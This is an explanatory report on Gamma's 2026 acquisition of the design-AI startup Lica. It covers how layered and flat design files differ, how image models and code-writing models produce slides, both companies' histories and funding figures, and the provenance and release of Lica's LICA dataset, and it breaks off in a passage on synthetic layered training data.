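# Gamma's acquisition of Lica and its design research lab

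## The deal in brief and how a design file works

In August 2026, Gamma, which makes AI software for presentations, documents and websites, acquired Lica, a small startup that studied how AI models handle graphic design. Lica's co-founders, Priyaa Kalyanaraman and Purvanshi Mehta, took charge of a new design research lab at Gamma. The companies did not disclose the price.

Gamma's product turns a typed request, a set of notes or a document into finished slides. Users can share the slides as a web link or export them to PowerPoint, Google Slides, PDF or PNG, according to Gamma. Lica made material for researchers. *LICA* (Hirsch, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of about 1.55 million designs that the startup presented in March 2026. In April it followed with *Graphic-Design-Bench* (2026), a set of 49 tests of how well AI models understand and produce designs. South Park Commons,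 one of the startup's investors, describes its purpose as "Training AI as a design partner" in the company profile *Lica*. Both the dataset and the tests depend on a distinction between two ways of storing a design.

### One slide in two forms

A flat image stores a design only as a grid of coloured pixels, while a layered file stores its separate editable parts, with their positions and styles. For example, a museum's slide might be 1920 pixels wide and 1080 high, with a photo of the garden filling the whole slide, a white headline near the bottom that reads "Visitors doubled in spring", and the museum's logo in the top right corner.

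As a flat image, this slide has 1920 × 1080 = 2,073,600 pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the image has about 6.2 million numbers before compression. It doesn't record where the headline starts or which letter a white patch belongs to.

As a layered design the same slide is three components, each with a few properties:

| Layer, from the bottom | Component | Main properties |
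|---|---|---|
| 1 | Photo | File: garden photo; frame 1920 × 1080 at left 0, top 0; photo behind the frame 1920 × 1280, shifted up by 100 |
| 2 | Headline | Text: "Visitors doubled in spring"; font Arimo, bold, 80 pixels; line height 96; white; left 120, top 900, width 1200 |
| 3 | Logo | Shapes stored as code; 180 × 180 at left 1680, top 60 |

A component is one part of a layered design. Hirsch and colleagues sort components into text, images, vector graphics and groups. A group holds other components, so a logo and the museum's name beside it can move together. The complete slide is a layout. A template is a set of one or more layouts that share a style but differ in content or arrangement. If the museum also has a title slide and a closing slide with the same font, colours and logo position, the three layouts form a template.

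The numbers in the left column give the layer order, which determines what covers what. If the photo were moved to the top, it would completely hide the headline and the logo, although both would still be in the file.

The photo has two sizes because the slide shows only part of it. Hirsch and colleagues explain that in Lica's format, an outer frame records the visible area, while an inner element records the full photo and how far it has shifted behind the frame. Here the photo is 200 rows taller than the slide, and the hidden rows remain available.

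The logo is a vector graphic, a picture stored as code that describes shapes, usually in the SVG format. The code for a circle gives its centre, radius and colour. Enlarging the circle tenfold means multiplying the radius by ten, and the edge stays sharp. A 180 × 180 pixel copy enlarged by the same amount would blur, because each original pixel would have to cover the area of a hundred. *ReDesign* (2026), a paper on recovering editable designs from pictures, recommends vector form for logos, icons and illustrations but finds that text and photos are often preserved better in other forms.

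Nobody can look at a layered design directly. A rendering engine, which is software that turns the description into the picture a person sees, has to draw it first. A web browser is one such engine. It starts with the lowest layer, crops the photo to its frame, breaks the headline into lines that fit its box, and paints each component over those beneath it. Where a component is partly transparent, the engine mixes the colours:

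new pixel = opacity × upper colour + (1 − opacity) × lower colour

Suppose the white headline (brightness 255) has an opacity of 0.8 and lies over a grey patch of the garden (brightness 100). Rendering gives the pixel there a brightness of 0.8 × 255 + 0.2 × 100 = 224, and a flat image keeps only the 224. Solid pale grey letters of brightness 224 would have produced the same pixel, so nobody can tell from that pixel alone what the designer put there.

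### Three edits to the slide

Suppose the museum recounts its tickets and "doubled" has to become "tripled". In the layered file, someone types four letters and the rendering engine redraws the line. In the flat image, someone has to erase the old letters, paint in the garden behind them, and draw new letters that match in font, size and edge smoothness. Because "trip" is narrower than "doub", the rest of the line must also move left, which exposes more parts of the garden that the file does not contain. An image model can repaint the slide, but *UniWorld-Design* (2026), a paper on AI models that work in layers, warns that this kind of editing may alter content that should stay the same.

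A designer can swap the photo in the layered file by changing the image's address and perhaps repositioning the new one behind the frame. The headline and logo stay where they are. In the flat image, the designer must first cut the headline and logo out of the old picture, including the edges of the letters, where white has already mixed with green.

*UniWorld-Design* describes a model for splitting a flat image back into layers and filling in what each object concealed, so that moving an object does not leave a hole. The model still had trouble with dense text and the edges of transparent areas. It was trained on designers' original layered files, because only those still held the hidden content. Layered files are therefore valuable as training material even for models whose input is a flat image.

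A layered file makes it easy to swap a photo, but the new photo may not suit the design. It might have a bright sky behind the white headline, for example. *DesignAsCode* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure in automated systems, where one model chooses white text, another then generates a bright background under it, and no later step fixes the clash.

The third job is to turn the slide into a square social media post of 1080 × 1080 pixels. It is a common need: these two canvas sizes account for about two-thirds of the designs in Lica's dataset. The flat image offers three poor choices:

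- Cropping removes 840 columns of pixels. The headline starts at column 120 and the logo ends at column 1860, so no square crop can hold both.
- Squeezing the slide to 56% of its width makes the letters and the visitors unnaturally thin.
- Shrinking the whole slide to fit leaves about 472 empty rows to fill.

In the layered design, nine numbers change. The canvas and the photo's frame both become 1080 wide. The photo shrinks to 1620 × 1080, and its two shifts change so that the frame shows the best part of the garden. The logo's left position becomes 840, which keeps its 60-pixel margin. The headline's box narrows to 840, so the text wraps onto a second line, and the box moves up from 900 to 804 to make room. Somebody still has to choose those numbers well. A person can do it by eye, and Liu and colleagues present automatic conversion to new shapes as one benefit of keeping designs as code.

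### Painting pixels and writing structure

An AI system can produce the museum's slide in either form. An image model produces it as a grid of pixels. Most such models use diffusion, which starts from random noise and adjusts the whole grid step by step until it forms a picture that fits the request. Because all parts of the image develop together, light, texture and composition tend to be consistent with each other. *Editable Visual Design* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits these models with composition and lighting that code-writing models cannot match.

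The same process treats letters like any other shapes, which is why words can come out misspelled or distorted. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and Alibaba, adds that slides generated as images often contain invented text, are harder to control and take more computing power. Better image models may well fix the spelling, but they would still produce a flat image, with all the editing problems above. Some newer models generate several transparent layers instead of one picture, so the headline can be moved separately from the photo. The headline is still an image, however, so its font can't be changed and its text can't be retyped.

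A language model instead writes the slide as text. It may produce a list of components much like the table above, or code in HTML and CSS, the languages of web pages, which a browser then draws. The headline contains exactly the characters the model wrote, the logo sits at exact coordinates, and a user can change each part afterwards. A language model cannot practically write out a photo, so the text must point to a file from a library or an image model. Ye and colleagues note that systems without such a source have often used coloured blocks, gradients and emoji instead.

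Composition is the deeper weakness, because the model must choose coordinates before there is a picture to judge. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Code and Pixels* that this is why code-written slides keep reusing a few regular arrangements, because balance and empty space become visible only after rendering, when the model has already made the main decisions. Ye and colleagues describe the typical result as a big headline, a card and a rounded shadow.

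The usual remedy is to render the slide, check it and repair the code. In the system that Ye and colleagues built, a browser first renders the page while fixed rules detect parts that overflow their boxes or files that fail to load. A model that can interpret images then checks a screenshot for balance, alignment and readability, and the code-writing model fixes the problems found. This works well for local faults such as text running off the edge. It helps much less with a dull arrangement because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a fundamentally different composition requires a new proposal rather than a repair.

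The kind of code also affects the quality of the slides. The Peking University and Alibaba team had two models make slides in HTML and with Python scripts that build PowerPoint files. The HTML slides had better layouts, colours and variety, and could show mathematical formulas properly. Using one file per slide was also more robust than using one file for the whole presentation, because an error affected only its own slide.

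Several systems from the second half of 2026 combine painting and writing. Ye and colleagues have an image model paint a draft of the finished design for reference. The system then requests separate pictures, such as a background without text, and writes the page in code around them, so none of the draft's pixels reach the final file. Zhou and colleagues also use a painted draft to suggest an arrangement. They either fit the wording to the space in the draft or write the wording first and adjust the arrangement to fit it. The layouts became more alike when they removed the painted drafts.

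These combinations ease the trade-off, but they are still limited by the models inside them. If the image model produces an ordinary draft, the code-writing model has little to build on. Ye and colleagues showed only single pages, and they expect long presentations to be harder because fonts, colours and style must stay consistent across slides. They also reported examples instead of scores, arguing that people disagree about what looks good and that counting layers doesn't show whether a designer can get the file to do what they want.

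### What a lab could add

Gamma had access to strong models without Lica. *Gamma ravamps presentation platform to make output look more human* (Gillin, 2026) reports that Gamma's platform combines more than 20 models, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gamma chooses among them through internal evaluations and experiments on users, which measure, for example, whether people edit and share what they make or become paying customers. The models have improved, largely through work outside Gamma. Jon Noronha, Gamma's co-founder and chief product officer, told Gillin that they had become good enough for Gamma to let them write their own code and arrange elements freely, whereas earlier versions of the platform confined users to a limited set of components.

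Noronha has also favoured using existing models as they are. The summary of Sequoia Capital's interview with him, *Scaling the ‘Cursor for Slides’ to $50M ARR*, puts careful prompting and the coordination of several models ahead of fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. On that view, a company like Gamma could wait for the next model release.

The work at Peking University and Alibaba gives some reason to think specialised research can be worthwhile. The team had two stronger models, the "teachers", carry out more than 4,000 slide-making tasks, then trained two smaller open models on the results. The better of the smaller models outscored one of its teachers on the team's main test. But training on a single teacher's work usually lowered scores on a second test, which the training tasks were not designed to resemble. Scores rose on both tests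 when the team combined work from both teachers and discarded slides with visible faults. Even then, the stronger teacher, a general-purpose commercial model, stayed ahead of both smaller models. For a company that can afford a model of that class, such training looks more useful for cutting costs than for improving slides.

Lica had mostly produced data and tests rather than models. What can a design research lab add if Gamma and its competitors can all use the leading AI models, and those models keep improving without Gamma's help?

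## Gamma and Lica before 2026

The founders of Gamma and Lica began with the same complaint, that office workers were still using presentation software designed decades earlier. Gamma's first product had no AI features, and the company later reached $100 million a year in subscription income with models that other companies had trained. Lica used AI from the start and changed its product several times before publishing a dataset.

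### A presentation without fixed slides

Grant Lee, Jon Noronha and James Fox founded Gamma in 2020. They had met at Optimizely, whose software lets companies test different versions of a website on its visitors (Wang, Zhang and Moore, 2025, *Investing in Gamma*). Lee, the chief executive, is a former consultant and investment banker (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Gamma Raises $68 Million to Scale AI-Powered Visual Storytelling Platform*).

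Noronha told Asplund in July 2023, in *Jon Noronha, co-founder of Gamma, on building AI-powered slides*, that Gamma's founders had originally focused on how people watch slides rather than how they make them. Office workers spent hours every week sitting through presentations, and during the pandemic many would rather have read the material in advance. The founders wanted a format that suited both a live meeting and a person reading alone. They took inspiration from Notion, a writing and note-taking app that Noronha thought had reinvented the Word document by doing less.

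Gamma replaced the slide with the card. Saper (2021), in *The Canvas for Modern Work*, called the result a "modern memo", as easy to write as a document but still suitable for presenting. Users could put a Google spreadsheet, Loom video or Figma mockup inside a card, and the card updated whenever the original changed.

Cards also differ from slides in how they handle position. In PowerPoint, a user drags boxes around and the file stores each box's position, much as the museum's slide stored its headline at left 120, top 900. In Gamma, which never built that interface, users mostly typed, and the software stacked the content vertically and positioned it for each screen.

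Noronha gave Asplund two reasons for this choice. The first was that designs made by dragging boxes are fragile. A good designer can make a handsome sales deck, but the layout breaks once several colleagues have edited it. The second was that these designs suit only one shape of screen. A card can rearrange itself for a phone, so nobody has to work out new coordinates as the museum did for its square post. The drawback is that users have less control, because they can't drag a headline 40 pixels to the left.

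The venture capital firm Accel led Gamma's seed round, which it announced in October 2021. Amy Saper, then a partner at Accel, listed Eric Yuan of Zoom and Jeff Weiner of LinkedIn among the individual investors. Four years later, in *Investing in Gamma (again!)*, she recalled that Gamma had no revenue and only a handful of test users at the time of the round.

Gamma launched publicly in August 2022 with the slogan "Write like a doc, present like a deck." It was the top product of the day on Product Hunt, a website where people vote for new products, and about 10,000 people signed up. Sign-ups then grew steadily. *Grant Lee* (Lee, Moore and Wang, 2025) puts the total at 60,000 in eight months, or about 250 a day.

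Two problems had become clear by then. The founders had designed Gamma around the reader, but the person who writes a presentation chooses the software. New users also faced an empty deck after a short video tour, and according to Noronha, only a small share of them got far enough to see why the product was useful.

### What AI changed in 2023

Lee and colleagues credit the company with "ignoring AI for their first two years", but Noronha recalled trying GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, around the time of the founding. He wanted it to summarise long documents for readers, and found it "kind of a party trick".

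Noronha changed his mind in the summer of 2022. Stable Diffusion, an image model, had just come out, and OpenAI had been quietly improving GPT-3. When he repeated prompts from about a year earlier, the answers were much better. The team built prototypes through the autumn and relaunched Gamma with AI features in March 2023.

Gamma used AI so that new users didn't have to start with an empty deck. They typed a topic, or accepted a suggested one, and watched the software write a presentation. Within days of the relaunch, sign-ups rose from hundreds a day to about 10,000. By July, Gamma had received 50,000 sign-ups in one day, 200 times the daily average before the relaunch.

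AI features probably caused most of that jump, since the same small company had launched a similar product without them seven months earlier. But ChatGPT had appeared in between, and people were eager to try anything like it. Noronha acknowledged the hype and said much of it was self-serving. The figures he gave Asplund count sign-ups, so they don't measure how many people came back.

The relaunch also showed the team how people used AI drafts. Many generated a presentation and then edited it by hand, as they would in older software. Others didn't realise they could click on the text and type, and asked Gamma's support team how to change the words. Some asked the chat assistant to make a word bold, which took longer than doing it with the mouse.

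The assistant was more useful when the text and layout had to change together. Turning a paragraph into a timeline, for example, means drawing lines and markers and cutting the text into short dated entries. Noronha compared this to a Rubik's Cube, because fixing either the design or the content disturbs the other. If a tool only rewrites text or only moves boxes, the user has to fix the other part.

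By mid-2023, Gamma had a practical reason to care about editable output, because many users went on to edit their drafts. Flat images of slides would have saved users from starting with an empty deck just as well, but users couldn't have edited them.

### From slides to websites and social posts

Accel also led Gamma's next large funding round, a Series A in May 2024 that raised $12 million, according to Gamma's announcement. In *Our Series A in Gamma* (2024), Accel's Vas Natarajan wrote that Gamma's product made slides and websites and might later make any kind of content a business shares.

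Some users were already making more than slides. In 2023, Noronha told Asplund about one who had written an entire ebook in Gamma and another who was making a personal website. The cards made this easier because their content rearranges itself to fit a phone, like a web page.

By November 2025, people could also use Gamma to make documents and social media posts, Wang and colleagues reported. Gamma 3.0, then the latest version, included an AI agent that turned rough notes, documents or links into a finished presentation. Gamma had also opened an API, which lets other software request designs automatically. A company could, for instance, have a proposal made whenever a customer filled in a form. The first draft has to be better in cases like this, because the customer may be the first person to see it.

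Wang and colleagues attribute Gamma's spread largely to shared links. Anyone who received a Gamma presentation opened it on Gamma's website and so saw the product. The link to Gamma in Natarajan's 2024 post carries the tracking tags of a paid Google search campaign, so Lee and colleagues go too far in claiming that the company grew "without spending a dollar on advertising."

### The November 2025 figures

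On November 10, 2025, Gamma announced its Series B, led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Accel took part again, as did Uncork Capital, which Saper had since joined. Most of the well-known figures about Gamma come from that announcement. Andreessen Horowitz repeated several of them in its own post, which includes a disclaimer that the firm has not independently verified information from its portfolio companies.

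Cooley's *Gamma Secures $68 Million Series B* (2025) confirms the size of the round, the valuation and the main investors, but Cooley is Gamma's law firm. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimated Gamma's revenue itself but relied on Gamma for the number of users.

| Figure | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Annual recurring revenue | Over $100 million | Gamma; Sacra estimates $102 million |
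| Profitability | Profitable for over two years | Gamma |
| Staff | About 50 | Gamma; Sacra gives 52 |
| Users | 70 million | Gamma |
| Paying subscribers | Over 600,000 | Gamma, as reported by Sacra |
| Series B | $68 million at a $2.1 billion valuation | Gamma; Cooley |

Annual recurring revenue is a company's current monthly subscription income multiplied by twelve. If subscribers pay $8.5 million in October, annual recurring revenue is $102 million, even if the company took in far less over the previous twelve months. This gap matters for Gamma because it grew so fast. Sacra puts Gamma's annual recurring revenue at $30.5 million at the end of 2024, so it more than tripled in the next ten months.

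Gamma's revenue per employee was about $2 million ($100 million ÷ 50 employees). Gamma has to pay for the AI models behind each design out of that revenue. The announcement did not include a profit figure.

Gamma's $2.1 billion valuation was 21 times its annual recurring revenue of $100 million. Sacra's *Gamma vs Anthropic* gives a multiple of 20.6, based on a slightly higher revenue estimate. Investors who pay that much expect further growth. The $68 million bought only about 3% of the company, and the valuation applies the price of that small stake to the whole company.

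Part of the Series B money went to early employees who sold some of their shares, and Gamma didn't say how much. The company had raised $23 million before that round and $91 million including it. The $23 million includes a $12 million Series A, which leaves about $11 million for the seed round and any other early funding.

The figure of 70 million users is the least informative. Wang and colleagues describe it as the number of people who have adopted Gamma since its launch, which would include anyone who tried it once in 2023. Gamma's own figure is still safer than the 100 million users that Lee and colleagues wrote of only a day after the company announced 70 million.

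Other figures in the announcement better show how much people used the product. Users were making over a million presentations, websites and other items a day, so at most about one in 70 users made something on a given day. In total, they had made more than 400 million items, an average of about six per user.

Fewer than 1% of users paid. Sacra's revenue estimate works out to about $170 a year, or $14 a month, per paying subscriber. That is between the prices of the two cheaper plans, $8 and $18 a month. A third plan cost $100 a month. Free users received a limited number of credits for AI work, so those who ran out had a reason to subscribe.

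Gamma could therefore afford to buy a small company by the end of 2025. It said it would spend the new money on product development and more staff, and didn't mention a research lab.

### DocuTok and the first idea for Lica

Lica began with the 2023 Craft Ventures AI Hackathon, a short software-building contest. Priyaa Kalyanaraman, then a product manager, found nobody to join her team, so she entered alone. She wrote specifications, split her app into small parts and had an AI tool from Replit, an online coding service, code each one. In 48 hours she had DocuTok, an app meant to make boring documents fun, and it won the $10,000 grand prize.

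This account comes from Replit, which was advertising its own product. Replit places the contest in early 2023, while Analytics India Magazine's *Lights, Camera, Action! Womenpreneur Duo Reinvent Text-to-Video AI* dates it to May. According to the magazine, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, was one of the judges and told Kalyanaraman that he would invest if she ever started a company. A few months later she left her job and joined South Park Commons, a community for people starting technology companies, and Masad asked when she planned to raise money.

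Kalyanaraman had worked at Microsoft, Snap and Waymo, the self-driving car company. At Microsoft she worked on automating presentation design, and the magazine credits her with starting an early version of Microsoft Designer, an app for making graphics. She came to think that business software, however advanced its AI, was always "five steps behind" what people could do on TikTok or Instagram.

A mutual friend introduced Kalyanaraman to Purvanshi Mehta, who had also worked at Microsoft, as an applied scientist. Mehta's Sessionize speaker profile, *Purvanshi Mehta*, lists research since 2018 on multimodal AI, which combines text, images and other kinds of data, and work on the early teams for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for Office. So Kalyanaraman knew design products, Mehta knew AI models, and both had seen firsthand how hard it was to add AI to PowerPoint and related products.

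Lica is short for "Lights, Camera, Action". Its founders first planned to turn documents, presentations and emails into videos. They thought people should be able to choose how they took in information, whatever format its author had used. Gamma's original idea also started with the audience.

Lica's technical plan also resembled Gamma's approach. Lica planned to combine its own models with open-source ones and let people adjust the result at several stages, for example by changing the background or the voice. Kalyanaraman told the magazine that the available models were in separate applications and that people needed one interface to connect them. The founders hoped to begin a small test in January 2024.

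They had also closed a pre-seed round, the small investment that often comes before a seed round. Analytics India Magazine names Masad, the venture firm Village Global, and Replit's head of AI, Michele Catasta, as backers but gives no amount.

### From recordings to editable designs

The first product was narrower than that plan. An older South Park Commons profile describes a tool that turned recorded messages into polished videos for sales, customer service and product teams. On January 13, 2025, the startup launched on Product Hunt as a "Video producer for product teams". Kalyanaraman called this Lica's "first product" in a comment there. Users uploaded a raw screen recording, and Lica turned it into a product demonstration with an AI voice, cuts and zooms. They could ask for changes in a chat or make them by hand.

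Making a video from a screen recording is much easier than making one from an email. With an email, a system has to generate everything the viewer sees. A recording already contains the pictures in the right order, so the system mainly has to determine what to cut, where to zoom and what the voiceover should explain. This may be why the founders narrowed their plan, but that is an inference from the products.

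Shortly before the launch, in December 2024, Lica raised a $4 million seed round led by Accel, according to Startup Intros' *Seed funding round for Lica World raising $4M in December 2024*. This database entry is incomplete, since it omits Lica's earlier pre-seed round. South Park Commons also names Accel as an investor but does not confirm the amount. If the entry is right, Accel, which had led Gamma's first two major rounds, also led Lica's seed round about 20 months before Gamma acquired the company.

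Lica's next known product dealt with still images. Kalyanaraman introduced herself as a co-founder of anything.design in *Turn AI images into editable designs*, also on Product Hunt. The undated post must be from after March 2025, when OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, because the tool worked on those images. *Users Can Now Turn AI Images Into Editable Designs With GPT-4o* (Smith, 2026) links the same tool to Lica's website, so anything.design was probably another name for a Lica product, not a separate company.

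Kalyanaraman complained that people got stuck when they tried to correct an AI image by writing more prompts. She said each prompt gained "a bit of what you asked" but lost something worth keeping. Her tool converted the flat image into a layered template in which users could change the text, fonts, colours and positions, or animate the words.

Lica then turned to companies that constantly need new advertising images. In her 2025 speaker profile, Mehta wrote of models that could become "the creative brain of a brand". According to Entrepreneur UK's *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a marketing team supplied product photos, brand colours and text, and Lica arranged them into editable designs that matched the brand. Users could ask for something "lighter", or closer to the spring campaign. Lica also wanted to use data on which advertisements sold well to improve later designs.

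The article reads like promotion, and its evidence is thin. It describes an unnamed fashion company in Los Angeles that used Lica to get from an idea to a running advertisement in 24 hours, produced more material, and saw more visitors become customers. The article doesn't say how large either increase was or what else changed in the same period. It also gives no test results for the design models that it calls the engine of the product.

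### The rendering engine and the turn to research

A tool that makes images editable needs a rendering engine to redraw the design after every change. Animation requires more rendering because five seconds of moving text at 30 frames a second takes 150 pictures, each with the letters in slightly different positions.

A web browser can do much of this. A company might still build its own engine so that a design looks the same in the editor, in the exported file and in the pictures used to train a model. Suppose the stored description puts a headline on one line, but the browser substitutes a wider font and the headline wraps onto a second line. The user gets an ugly design, and a model trained on that picture and description learns the wrong width for the text.

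Lica had some form of rendering software by March 2026, because Hirsch and colleagues supplied a rendered picture with each design in the dataset. The need for consistency is a plausible reason for Lica to build its own engine, and it fits both the products and the dataset. This is an inference, because neither founder gives this reason in the launch posts or in Mehta's profile.

Lica's reasons for turning to research are somewhat better documented. Mehta wrote in 2025 that design was still a "blind spot" for most models and that Lica was working on a solution. By then the startup's stated aim was to train its own foundation models for graphic design (foundation models are large models that can serve many tasks). Training them requires many designs with their structure intact, and tests that show where existing models fail. Lica published a dataset and a benchmark within the next year or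 so. Mehta was also returning to familiar work, having spent several years presenting research at AI conferences.

Business pressure may have played a part. Lica had moved from documents to recordings, then to AI images and brand marketing, in about two years, and startups seldom change direction that often when demand is strong. Its Product Hunt page shows 27 followers, but this is weak evidence of low demand because companies can find customers elsewhere. Lica never published revenue or user numbers that would settle the question.

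For a while, at least, Lica offered both finished designs to marketers and material for better design models to researchers. It released its dataset in March 2026. On March 5, *Beyond Prompts* presented the startup as a graphic designer for brands, and Smith was still recommending the image tool on March 28.

In the older profile, Lica's intended users were sales and product teams who wanted better videos. The newer profile by South Park Commons describes Lica as building "a substrate to train and evaluate AI models as design partners" and supporting research labs that work on design AI. It does not mention marketers.

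## Lica's dataset of layered designs, March 2026

In March 2026, Mehta and three colleagues described the LICA (Layered Image Composition Annotations) dataset. It has 1,550,244 layouts, which belong to about 972,000 templates. Fewer than 2% of the layouts (27,261) are animated.

An average layout has about 16 components. Across the dataset, Hirsch and colleagues count 8.1 million pieces of text, 7.0 million images, 5.3 million groups and 4.2 million vector graphics. Each layout comes with a description, a statement of what the user wanted and an analysis of its style, in ordinary English, so a model can learn to connect a request with a finished design.

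The layouts fall into 20 categories, but Instagram posts (38.7%) and presentations (28.9%) make up two-thirds of them. Educational material is third at 8.1%. This mix suits Gamma, which makes both presentations and social media posts. The dataset is much less useful for charts, because only about 300 components are charts or other data graphics, roughly one for every 5,000 layouts. Designers may have drawn more charts out of ordinary shapes, but those drawings don't record which number each bar stands for.

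Only 107,728 templates, or 11%, have more than one layout. The other 864,000 or so have one each. The multi-layout templates contain about 686,000 layouts, or 44% of the dataset, and these layouts are the most useful for learning how to keep a presentation consistent from slide to slide. More than a third of the multi-layout templates have at least ten layouts, and the largest have 24.

Hirsch and colleagues give several totals twice, with different values:

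| Total | Higher figure | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| Layouts | 1,550,244 | 1,548,444 |
| Templates | 971,850 | 971,670 |
| Templates with several layouts | 107,728 | 105,928 |
| Animated layouts | 27,261 | 27,257 |
| Components | 24.6 million | 20.6 million |

A late addition of 180 templates with ten layouts each could explain the first two gaps, of 1,800 layouts and 180 templates. But it would have raised the number of templates with several layouts by only 180, and the two figures for that number differ by 1,800, so at least one of them may be a mistake. The gap of four million components is close to the number of vector graphics, but Hirsch and colleagues don't explain it. Apart from the component total, the differences are too small to affect the percentages above.

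### How the dataset records a design

Here is how the headline on the museum's slide might look as a text component. This invented example uses simplified property names, and it adds a yellow word and an animation to the original slide:

```
{
  "type": "text",
  "text": "Visitors doubled in spring",
  "left": 120, "top": 900, "width": 1200, "height": 96,
  "autoHeight": true,
  "font": "Arimo", "size": 80, "weight": 700,
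  "color": "#FFFFFF", "opacity": 1,
  "lineHeight": 96, "letterSpacing": 0, "align": "left",
  "curvature": 0,
  "styleRanges": [
    { "start": 9, "end": 16, "color": "#FFD400" }
  ],
  "startTime": 1.0, "duration": 5.0,
  "animation": { "type": "rise", "length": 0.8 }
}
```

When automatic height is on, the box grows if the headline wraps onto a second line, as it did on the square post. A nonzero curvature bends the text into an arc, as on a badge or round logo. The dataset has about 105,000 curved text boxes, 240,000 rotated ones and more than 2,700 font families.

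The style ranges change the look of individual characters. Counting from zero, the range from 9 up to (but not including) 16 covers the seven letters of "doubled" and turns them yellow. If the museum changes the word to "tripled", which also has seven letters, the range still fits. If it changes the word to "quadrupled", the yellow stops after "quadrup" unless the software also updates the range. A model that edits text in this format has to make sure the ranges still match the text.

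An image is recorded at the two levels described earlier, the visible frame and the full photo behind it. The museum's photo is shifted up by 100, leaving 100 rows hidden above the frame and 100 below. The museum can show more sky by reducing the shift to 40, which uncovers 60 rows at the top. A separate clip path can cut the photo to a circle or another shape, again without deleting the rest.

For animation, each component can have a start time, a duration and a description of its movement. The headline above appears after one second and stays visible for five. It takes 0.8 seconds to rise into place and then stops. An easing curve sets how its speed changes on the way. Suppose it rises 60 pixels and slows down as it arrives:

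top = 900 + 60 × (1 − u)³

Here u goes from 0 to 1 during the movement. The headline starts at 960, reaches 907.5 halfway through and ends at 900. At a steady speed, it would be at 930 halfway through.

Most animations in the dataset are short entrances like this one, lasting 0.56 to 1.12 seconds, according to a later Lica paper, *Evaluating Design Video Generation* (Deganutti, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that many of the dataset's 30 or so movement names are hard to tell apart on screen. For example, "rise" and "ascend" both move a component upward. The researchers therefore grouped the names into ten broader classes for their tests.

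### Earlier design datasets

Hirsch and colleagues compare LICA with four earlier collections. They say the Magazine dataset has about 4,000 layouts, and the research library TIB gives the exact number as 3,919.

| Dataset | Designs | Subject | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine | 3,919 | Magazine pages | Boxes in six categories; keywords |
| PKU-PosterLayout | 9,974 | Advertising posters | Boxes for logos, text and the shapes behind text |
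| Crello | About 24,000 | Many kinds of design | Position and style of each element |
| CGL | 60,548 | Advertising posters | Boxes for logos, text, shapes behind text and decorations |
| LICA | 1,550,244 | 20 categories | Full component records, groups and animation |

LICA is about 26 times as large as CGL and 65 times as large as Crello. It is also more detailed, which matters at least as much as its size. A dataset of boxes would record the museum's headline only as a text area, 1200 pixels wide and 96 high, at a certain position. A model could learn from many such boxes where headlines usually go, but not which fonts or colours go together.

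Crello, from 2021, is much closer to LICA. It covers many formats and records text styles, but it has no nested groups and doesn't distinguish between types of vector graphics. None of the four earlier datasets includes animation.

### How Lica made and checked the data

Hirsch and colleagues report that they chose the design categories, then had a language model write varied briefs for each. Outside annotators used Lica's own rendering engine to create new designs that met those briefs, usually in several styles. Because the annotators worked directly in the layered format, every design had a complete record from the start.

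Software then checked each file for structural errors. A review team looked at the picture, the component types, the layer order and the details of the text, and sent faulty layouts back to the annotators. Hirsch and colleagues don't report how many layouts failed or how often two reviewers disagreed, so the error rate of the finished dataset is unknown.

A month later, Lica gave a different account of where the designs came from. In *Graphic-Design-Bench*, Hirsch, Mehta and three co-authors describe the same dataset as real-world templates "sourced from a commercial design platform", which they don't name. Two people worked on both papers, so a misunderstanding between separate teams probably doesn't explain the difference.

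The first account is hard to accept in full because the work would have taken so much time and money. At ten minutes per layout, 1.55 million layouts would take about 258,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 130 people. Even if Lica had spent all of its reported $4 million seed round on annotators, it could have paid only $2.58 per layout. This is only a rough check, since variants of a template take less time than new designs and Lica had other money.

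Some details in the March paper also fit a process that began with existing designs. Annotators could import design assets into the engine, and reviewers checked that the component record accurately reproduced the rendered design. One of the printed briefs is for a slide with two abstract figures leaning in for a kiss, which reads more like a description of a finished picture than a customer's request. Both accounts could be partly true if annotators converted templates from a platform and then made new versions of them, but neither paper describes this.

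The origin of the designs affects what Gamma acquired. If annotators made them for Lica, the startup probably owned them outright. If they came from a platform, Gamma's right to train on them may depend on an unpublished agreement. The origin also affects what a model can learn. Templates from a platform show what professional designers thought customers would want, while designs made to order reflect a language model's prediction of what people ask for.

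### What Lica released

Hirsch and colleagues state on the first page of their paper that the dataset and code are available in a GitHub repository, but near the end they offer only a sample of about 1,000 layouts from all categories.

Later users of the data support the smaller figure. *Detect Anything in Graphic Design* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,148 publicly released layouts, as does Lica's description of its benchmark. That is about one layout in every 1,350. Lica's researchers used 989 still layouts for the benchmark and found 136 video layouts in the public release, for a total of 1,125. The remaining 23 may fit neither description.

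Lica offers the 136 video layouts separately as *GDBench-Video* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The page shows 884 downloads in one month, though a single user can account for many of them.

The sample is also simpler than the full dataset, because Hirsch and colleagues flattened its groups to make the files easier to process. A flattened file doesn't record that the museum's logo and the name beside it belong together. Nested groups were one of LICA's main advantages over Crello. Some groups may have survived, since Deganutti and colleagues report finding animated groups in the public video layouts.

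### What researchers have done with it

In May 2026, another team tried to get around the shortage of layered files by making artificial ones. In *Does Synthetic Layered Design Data Benefit Layered Design Decomposition?*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) set out to use them to train a model that splits a flat image into layers. They began with 18,000 designs from PrismLayersPro, a collection of layered images that the LICA paper's comparison omits. PrismLayersPro takes its layouts from real designs, but an image model generated the pictures.

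To make each artificial design, their software keeps an existing design's background and removes one to four of the layers in front. It then adds layers from up to four other designs and sometimes a photo, a line of text or a cut-out object. It tries up to 300 random positions for a new layer and picks the one with the least overlap. The resulting picture comes with a perfect record of its layers but may make little sense as a design. One example combines a bicycle, a large teal circle and the word "RIMBERIO".

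Wu and colleagues then trained the same model on 18,000 designs from each source. They measured how closely the recovered layers matched the correct ones with PSNR, which is expressed in decibels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ mean squared pixel error)

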